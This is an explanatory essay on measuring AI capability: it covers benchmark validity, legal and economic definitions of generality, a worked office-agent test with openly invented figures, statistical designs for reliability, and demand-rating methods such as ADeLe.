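Even a secure benchmark may not measure the ability in its name. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) made this argument in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The paper's title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a *Sesame Street* character, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum has rooms for categories such as small objects and objects found on walls, and its last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

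Raji and colleagues compare the museum to benchmarks such as ImageNet and GLUE. In the standard version of ImageNet, models sort photographs into 1,000 categories, more than 100 of which are dog breeds. GLUE is a collection of nine language tasks. The designers of both benchmarks chose tasks partly because suitable data existed, and researchers then treated high scores as evidence of general progress in vision or language understanding. Raji and colleagues recommend using benchmarks to test specific, clearly described tasks.

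Every examination is a sample, and its result can support claims about wider ability if someone has checked that performance on the sample predicts performance outside it. A driving test covers a few streets, but we let people who pass it drive elsewhere. Examiners know that a person who can park and turn on one street can usually do so on the next. AI systems can fail at tasks that look nearly identical to ones they have mastered, so their benchmark scores need separate evidence that they predict performance on other tasks.

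A benchmark's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the concept it claims to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half were meant to measure abstract qualities such as reasoning or harmlessness without clearly defining them. About 27% relied on convenience sampling, meaning the designers used questions that were easy to obtain. One example is taking questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners will have chosen easy numbers, so a good score doesn't show that a model can do the same calculations with larger ones.

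Only 16% of the studies used statistical tests to compare models. Without such a test, a reader can easily mistake luck for progress. If two models each have an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, the difference between their scores on 100 questions has a standard error of 5.7 points, so one will often lead by five points or more even though they are equally good. The review covered published research, so its percentages may not apply to companies' private tests.

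### Generality in European law

The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets special duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently and are suitable for use in many other products. This definition is based on breadth, but it doesn't specify how wide the range must be or what success rate counts as competent. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission mostly replaces this judgement with a proxy, presuming that a model qualifies if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

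The definition doesn't require transfer, so a model could qualify by doing a thousand familiar tasks even if it failed at every new one. A model that quickly learns new skills within one narrow field might not qualify. The definition also leaves out reliability. A model can be competent on average at many tasks and still give a different answer each time it is asked the same question.

These omissions are reasonable in a definition meant to determine which developers must document their models and meet related duties. Other parts of the Act cover some of what it leaves out. When the Commission decides whether a model poses a systemic risk, it can consider how well the model adapts to new tasks. High-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, must be appropriately accurate and robust, and perform consistently throughout their lifetime. A buyer might still read "general-purpose" as "suitable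 for any purpose", which the legal category doesn't establish.

### Exposed jobs and completed work

Forecasts about employment can mix the dimensions too. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues estimated how much language models could affect American work. They counted a task as exposed if a model, alone or with additional software, could halve the time a person needs to do it without lowering quality. About 80% of workers were in jobs where at least 10% of tasks were exposed, and about 19% were in jobs where at least half were. People and GPT-4 judged exposure from task descriptions, without testing a model on the tasks. The researchers didn't predict whether or when employers would use the models.

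The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as product design, architecture, video and data analysis. The agents received the same briefs and files as the freelancers, and people judged whether a reasonable client would accept the results. The best agent at the time produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

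The two results are compatible. A task counts as exposed if a model could help someone do it faster, but a freelance project succeeds only if an agent completes all of it to a client's standard. Because errors compound, an agent could do most parts of a project acceptably but rarely complete the whole project. A freelancer who corrected the failed parts could still save many hours. The exposure study therefore gives an upper estimate of how widely models could help, while the freelance test shows how rarely the agents of 2025 could replace the freelancer. The test also included much visual and audio work, which is harder for language models than writing or programming.

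Agents have improved considerably since then, so 2.5% no longer describes the best ones. On AutomationBench, Astra's 41.4% is more than double Sol's 18.1%. However, Tech Trenches notes that Astra's launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work, which covers tasks from 44 occupations. On Artificial Analysis's version of the test, Astra ranked well below Sol, according to Live Science. Astra's better result in automated workflows is therefore weak evidence about professional work in general, and neither result shows how often it could do a whole job without supervision.

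### The case for single scores

Despite these problems, a single score has the advantage of being much cheaper than a full set of measurements. Running Astra eight times on ARC-AGI-3 at maximum effort in the Standard harness would cost about $209,000, and that would be enough for a rough estimate of how often it can repeat its successes.

Single scores also make it harder to choose a flattering comparison, provided everyone agrees on the index in advance. OpenAI's launch table has 40 rows, so a supporter of Astra can cite its 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, while a critic can cite Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge on which it scored 57.2% to Claude Fable 5.1's 65.0%.

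The strongest defence of single scores is that they often predict other results, as Epoch AI and Ruan and colleagues found. An index is a sensible way to cut a list of fifty models to five. It is much less useful for choosing among those five, because models with similar averages can have different strengths and weaknesses. Astra and Sol, for example, tied at 61, but one was far less likely to invent an answer and the other did better with long documents.

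## Designing tests that report the three separately

Someone choosing among a few leading models needs separate figures for breadth, transfer and reliability. An evaluator can get all three from one test by varying the domain, the familiarity of the task, the wording and the tools one at a time. The evaluator also has to run each task several times to see whether the model repeats its successes.

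### A worked test

Suppose a company is considering an agent for office work in accounts, scheduling and correspondence. An evaluator lists the tasks staff did over the past year and sorts them by domain and familiarity. Familiar tasks follow methods that textbooks and online guides describe, while unfamiliar ones need a method the company devised and never published, such as its own way of dividing shared costs between departments. The evaluator draws 20 tasks of each kind at random from every domain, 120 in all, and gives the agent the written rules it needs. The evaluator also has new employees try some of both kinds, to check that the unfamiliar tasks aren't simply harder.

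Before the first attempt, the evaluator fixes the harness, the budget, the grading rules and a threshold of four successes in five. The agent then attempts each task five times with the original wording and tools, starting with an empty memory each time. It makes five more attempts with reworded requests, after a person has checked that the meaning is the same. The last five use the original wording, but the tools have renamed fields and a different date format. That makes 1,800 attempts. The results below are invented.

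| Tasks | Average success | Solved at least 4 times in 5 | Solved 5 times in 5 | Average when reworded | Average with changed tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts, familiar | 94% | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 93% | 81% |
| Accounts, unfamiliar | 55% | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 54% | 47% |
| Scheduling, familiar | 81% | 15 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 80% | 79% |
| Scheduling, unfamiliar | 79% | 14 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 78% | 74% |
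| Correspondence, familiar | 90% | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 71% | 88% |
| Correspondence, unfamiliar | 81% | 16 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 60% | 80% |
| All | 80% | 93 of 120 | 70 of 120 | 73% | 75% |

The agent's breadth on this sample is 93 tasks. It transfers poorly in accounts, where average success falls from 94% to 55% on unfamiliar methods, and well in scheduling, where average success hardly changes. But it is inconsistent at scheduling, succeeding on all five attempts for only 13 of the 40 tasks. In correspondence it usually repeats its successes, but rewording lowers its average success by about 20 points.

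The company could therefore let the agent handle routine accounts until someone changes the software, and have staff continue to apply the company's own cost-sharing method. A person would need to review every scheduling result. A standard request form might solve most of the problem with correspondence. The company couldn't have worked out any of these arrangements from the overall average of 80%.

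The company shouldn't conclude from the scheduling counts that the agent can do 29 of the 40 tasks and can't do the other 11. If every task had the same 80% chance of success on each attempt, about 74% of them would reach at least four successes in five attempts by luck alone, and 29 of 40 is about 73%.

The 39-point gap in accounts has a standard error of about 12 points, calculated from the differences between tasks, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 16 to 62 points. Treating the 100 attempts in each row as independent would give a standard error of 5.5 points, which is too small because five attempts at one task are much less informative than one attempt at each of five tasks. The transfer problem in accounts is real, though its size is uncertain. The 9-point gap in correspondence could easily be chance.

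### Splitting the variation by source

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational testing in the 1960s and early 1970s, divides the variation in scores among its sources. In the worked test these are the task ($t$), the conditions ($c$), the interaction between the two ($tc$), and chance differences between repeated attempts ($a$). The interaction arises when a change of wording or tools affects some tasks more than others. With $n_t$ tasks, $n_c$ sets of conditions and $n_a$ attempts at each combination, the variance of the error in the average is

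$$\frac{\sigma_t^2}{n_t} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{n_c} + \frac{\sigma_{tc}^2}{n_t n_c} + \frac{\sigma_a^2}{n_t n_c n_a}$$

Suppose the 1,800 attempts give variances of 0.080 for tasks, 0.001 for conditions, 0.022 for their interaction and 0.080 for attempts. Tasks and attempts each account for about 44% of the total, and the interaction accounts for 12%. The agent is therefore uneven across tasks and inconsistent on many of them. Changing the conditions has little effect on its average score but a considerable effect on its scores for particular tasks.

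The same variances help the evaluator decide how to spend 1,800 attempts next time.

| Tasks | Sets of conditions | Attempts at each combination | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1 | 15 | 4.4 points |
| 120 | 3 | 5 | 3.3 points |
| 120 | 15 | 1 | 2.8 points |
| 600 | 3 | 1 | 2.3 points |

Running 600 tasks once under each set of conditions gives the most precise average. But with only one attempt per combination, nobody can tell whether a failure came from the new wording or from chance, so the test no longer measures consistency. A sensible compromise is to run many tasks once and repeat a random subset. The calculation also assumes that the three sets of conditions are a random sample of those the agent will meet, and three is too few to estimate $\sigma_c^2$ well.

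Jo and Wilson use a different method, the clustered bootstrap, for a similar problem with language models. They repeatedly draw questions at random from the test, keeping all the phrasings of each question together, and recalculate the average each time. The spread of these averages shows how uncertain the score is. The bootstrap requires fewer assumptions than the formula but doesn't show which source of variation to reduce.

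### Proving a success rate above 99%

Five attempts can reveal serious inconsistency but can't establish high reliability. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds more than 99% of the time, an evaluator needs so many successes in a row that an agent at exactly 99% would produce them less than 5% of the time:

$$0.99^n < 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n > \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

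Showing with 95% confidence that a system succeeds at least 99% of the time takes 299 attempts without a failure, or 473 attempts with one failure. A 90% success rate takes 29 attempts without a failure, and a 99.9% rate takes 2,995.

An agent that is as reliable as the test requires will often fail it. An agent with a true success rate of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 attempts without a failure. Even at 99.9%, the chance is 74%.

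For short tasks with automatic grading, 299 attempts cost little. But if the task is a report that takes a skilled person a day, each attempt costs $50 in computing, and a specialist needs half an hour to grade it, the evaluator spends about $15,000 on computing and 150 hours on grading for a single task. At the price of GPT-6 Astra's cheapest official run on the ARC-AGI-3 games, 299 runs would cost about $5.2 million. Claims of 99% reliability on long tasks will therefore usually depend on extrapolation from shorter tasks or on records from actual use.

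The evaluator also has to decide whether to repeat one task or sample many. If an agent succeeds 299 times on one task, the result applies only to that task. Succeeding once on each of 299 randomly drawn tasks supports a claim about the agent's average success rate over all the tasks they were drawn from, though it may still fail a few of those tasks every time. Both designs assume that attempts are independent and conditions stay the same, so the result may no longer hold after the provider updates the model.

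### Features that explain failure

Grouping results by domain, such as accounts and scheduling, shows where an agent fails but not why. In *Not a Number*, Burnell, Burden and colleagues (2022) proposed labelling each test item with features that might explain the result. They compare two self-driving cars with similar success rates. One drives almost perfectly in clear weather and struggles on winding roads in fog, while the other crashes occasionally for no apparent reason. The first car's owner can predict when it is likely to struggle and avoid using it then.

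Test designers can separate relevant features, which should make a task harder, from irrelevant ones, which should not. In driving, fog is relevant and the colour of an obstacle is not. Varying the relevant features measures how much difficulty a system can handle, and varying the irrelevant ones tests its robustness. The same feature can be relevant in one case and irrelevant in another, since the colour of a traffic light matters a great deal.

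The study tried this on results from 68 agents on 99 simple tasks in the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which software agents look for rewards in a simulated arena. Two agents, Sparklemotion and Juohmaru, had similar success rates. Juohmaru did well when the reward was large and close, whereas Sparklemotion's results showed no clear pattern by size or distance. Sparklemotion also did better when the reward was on its left, which should have made no difference.

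This method also makes a score less dependent on the mix of items. If an agent succeeds on 50 of 100 navigation trials and the evaluator adds 1,000 trials with the reward straight ahead, its average can rise to 95% with no gain in ability. Burnell and colleagues instead average success within each combination of features and then across the combinations, so adding easy trials doesn't give them more weight.

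### ADeLe

ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) extends the idea from a few features of one game to language tasks in general. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in April 2026, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. The test set has 16,108 items from 20 existing benchmarks, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*.

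First, GPT-4o uses written rubrics to rate each item's demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, attention, knowledge of natural science and how unusual the item is. Ratings run from 0 to 5, and with each level, it takes a group ten times larger to find one person who would succeed. At level 3, a group of 1,000 people should have about a 95% chance of including such a person, which implies that about three in 1,000 would succeed. A nineteenth scale records how hard the answer is to guess.

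The second step is to estimate a model's ability on each scale. Most items make several demands at once, so the researchers count an item towards a scale only if no other demand has a higher rating. An item rated 2 for knowledge and 3 for logic counts towards logic but not knowledge. They then fit a falling curve to the model's success rate at each level. Ability is the area under this curve, as capability was in the 2021 study of generality, and is normally close to the level at which the model succeeds half the time.

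Suppose a model solves 99%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 20% of the logic items at levels 1 to 5. Its ability is about 4, but it can't be trusted with level 4 items because it fails half of them. Its success rate drops to 90% at about level 2.4. As with time horizons, someone who needs dependable work should ask for the level at a higher success rate than 50%.

The third step is prediction. For each of 15 language models, the researchers trained a small program on the demand ratings and the model's past results. The program uses a new item's ratings to estimate the model's probability of success. Microsoft's *ADeLe* says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This figure probably measures discrimination, meaning how well the predictions separate successes from failures, rather than the share of correct predictions, because the study's supplement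 reports discrimination figures of about that size. The difference matters because GPT-4o solved 71% of the items, so predicting success every time would be right 71% of the time.

The supplement gives detailed results for a reduced version with only six scales, which generally lowers discrimination by 0.01 to 0.03.

| | Items solved | Discrimination on tasks already sampled | On new tasks | On new benchmarks |
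|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| o1-mini | 77% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| o1 | 84% | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

Random guesses would score 0.5, so the ratings contain information even about benchmarks not used to train the predictor. But predictions for the two reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, were noticeably worse on new benchmarks. For GPT-4o, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates grew from 1.3 to 5.9 percentage points. All these models are well behind current ones, and predicting a newer model's performance requires running it on the test set first.

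ADeLe also helps explain contradictory results. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another because the second is much more demanding. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) concludes that both sides of the dispute over whether AI can reason are partly right.

ADeLe describes breadth better than transfer or reliability. Its rating for unusual items gives some indication of transfer, though unusual wording isn't the same as an unfamiliar method. ADeLe provides little information about reliability. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that two similar phrasings would normally get the same ratings even if the model answers one correctly and the other wrongly. An evaluator could measure reliability by repeating and rewording a sample of items at each level.

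Cost is less of an obstacle than it is for long tasks. The researchers offer a reduced set of 6,179 items that produces ability profiles similar to those from the full set, and *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose smaller subsets of existing benchmarks.

### From profiles to jobs

An employer has to connect such a profile to actual work. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) used 19,535 rated benchmark items to estimate profiles for six systems from Google and OpenAI. Separately, 410 employees in six kinds of work each chose the five activities most important to their jobs. For each activity, they divided 100 points among the five capabilities it needed most.

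The systems had similar profiles, strongest in knowledge, language and social understanding and weakest in reasoning about objects and actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro stood out in planning. The employees' answers also overlapped heavily, with planning, knowledge, memory and language important in nearly every activity.

The researchers then combine each system's capability levels into a suitability score by taking a geometric mean, weighted by the employees' points. A low level pulls this mean down more than it would an ordinary average. Suppose an activity needs language and planning equally, and one system has levels of 16 and 1 while another has 5 and 5. The first system has the higher ordinary average, 8.5 against 5, but the lower geometric mean, 4 against 5. The better choice depends on whether good language can make up for bad planning in that job.

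A suitability score only compares systems with each other. The employees said how important planning is but not how difficult it gets, so a system can rank first for an activity and still be unable to do it. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores to pick candidates for a trial. Their method recovered the true profiles of simulated agents well, but the simulation used the same assumptions as the analysis. Nobody has yet shown that the scores predict success at work.

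### Explicit theories of capability

The choice between an ordinary and a geometric mean reflects an assumption about what makes someone capable of a job. Jo and Wilson want evaluators to state such assumptions openly. In one experiment, they analysed the same answers with two statistical models of skill. The first allowed only poor social reasoning as a cause of bad film recommendations. The second also allowed for a lack of knowledge about the world, and it gave the language models markedly higher scores for social reasoning.

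They propose that evaluators publish an Evaluation Card with four entries: what a higher score means, what structure the tasks have, which sources of variation the test averages over or holds fixed, and whether the conclusions hold under another plausible theory. For the worked test, the card would show that the threshold for breadth is four in five and that the harness never changed, so readers would know that the results may not hold in another harness.

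Jo and Wilson discuss two objections. Some engineers regard benchmarks as quick tools for improving a model, for which a plain average is good enough. Others care only whether a score predicts results in real use. Both have a point, since a developer quickly comparing two versions of a model hardly needs a theory of capability. But the developer does need one when the same average appears in a launch announcement and buyers read it as a measure of general ability.

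### Secret training data, ageing tests and training to the measure

Under any design, evaluators must partly guess what was in the training data, which most developers keep secret. The company's private accounting method may closely resemble one in an old manual that the agent was trained on. Suppose a quarter of the supposedly unfamiliar accounts tasks were really familiar, and the agent solved those 94% of the time. To average 55%, it must have solved the others only 42% of the time, so the true gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks would be 52 points, not 39. If tasks are written after a model's release, the model can't have seen the exact questions in training, but it may still have seen the methods.

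A private test also becomes less private with use, because providers receive the questions, and former staff, contractors and published examples reveal its style. An evaluator can replace a third of the tasks each year and compare results on the old and new ones. If earlier models scored about the same on both sets but a new model does much better on the old tasks, those tasks have probably leaked.

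Demand ratings have a different weakness, because language models supply them. Prunty and colleagues respond to the objection that this is circular by pointing out that the rating model only applies rubrics that human experts wrote. But their two raters, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, disagreed so much on two of the 18 capabilities that the researchers dropped those capabilities. One was prospective memory, or remembering to do something later, which many office jobs require. Even when the raters agree, both could be wrong. For example, both might rate counting the letters in a word as trivial because it is easy for people, and miss what makes it hard for a language model.

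Developers can also train towards any public measure, including separate scores for transfer and reliability, but this does more damage to transfer scores. Training an agent on thousands of reworded scheduling requests may make it better at exactly what its users need, in which case it deserves a higher robustness score. Training it on thousands of invented accounting methods would be what Chollet calls "buying" skill with extra practice, and a higher transfer score would be weak evidence that the agent can handle unfamiliar methods. Evaluators can therefore publish a reliability test in some detail, but they have to keep inventing new tests of transfer.
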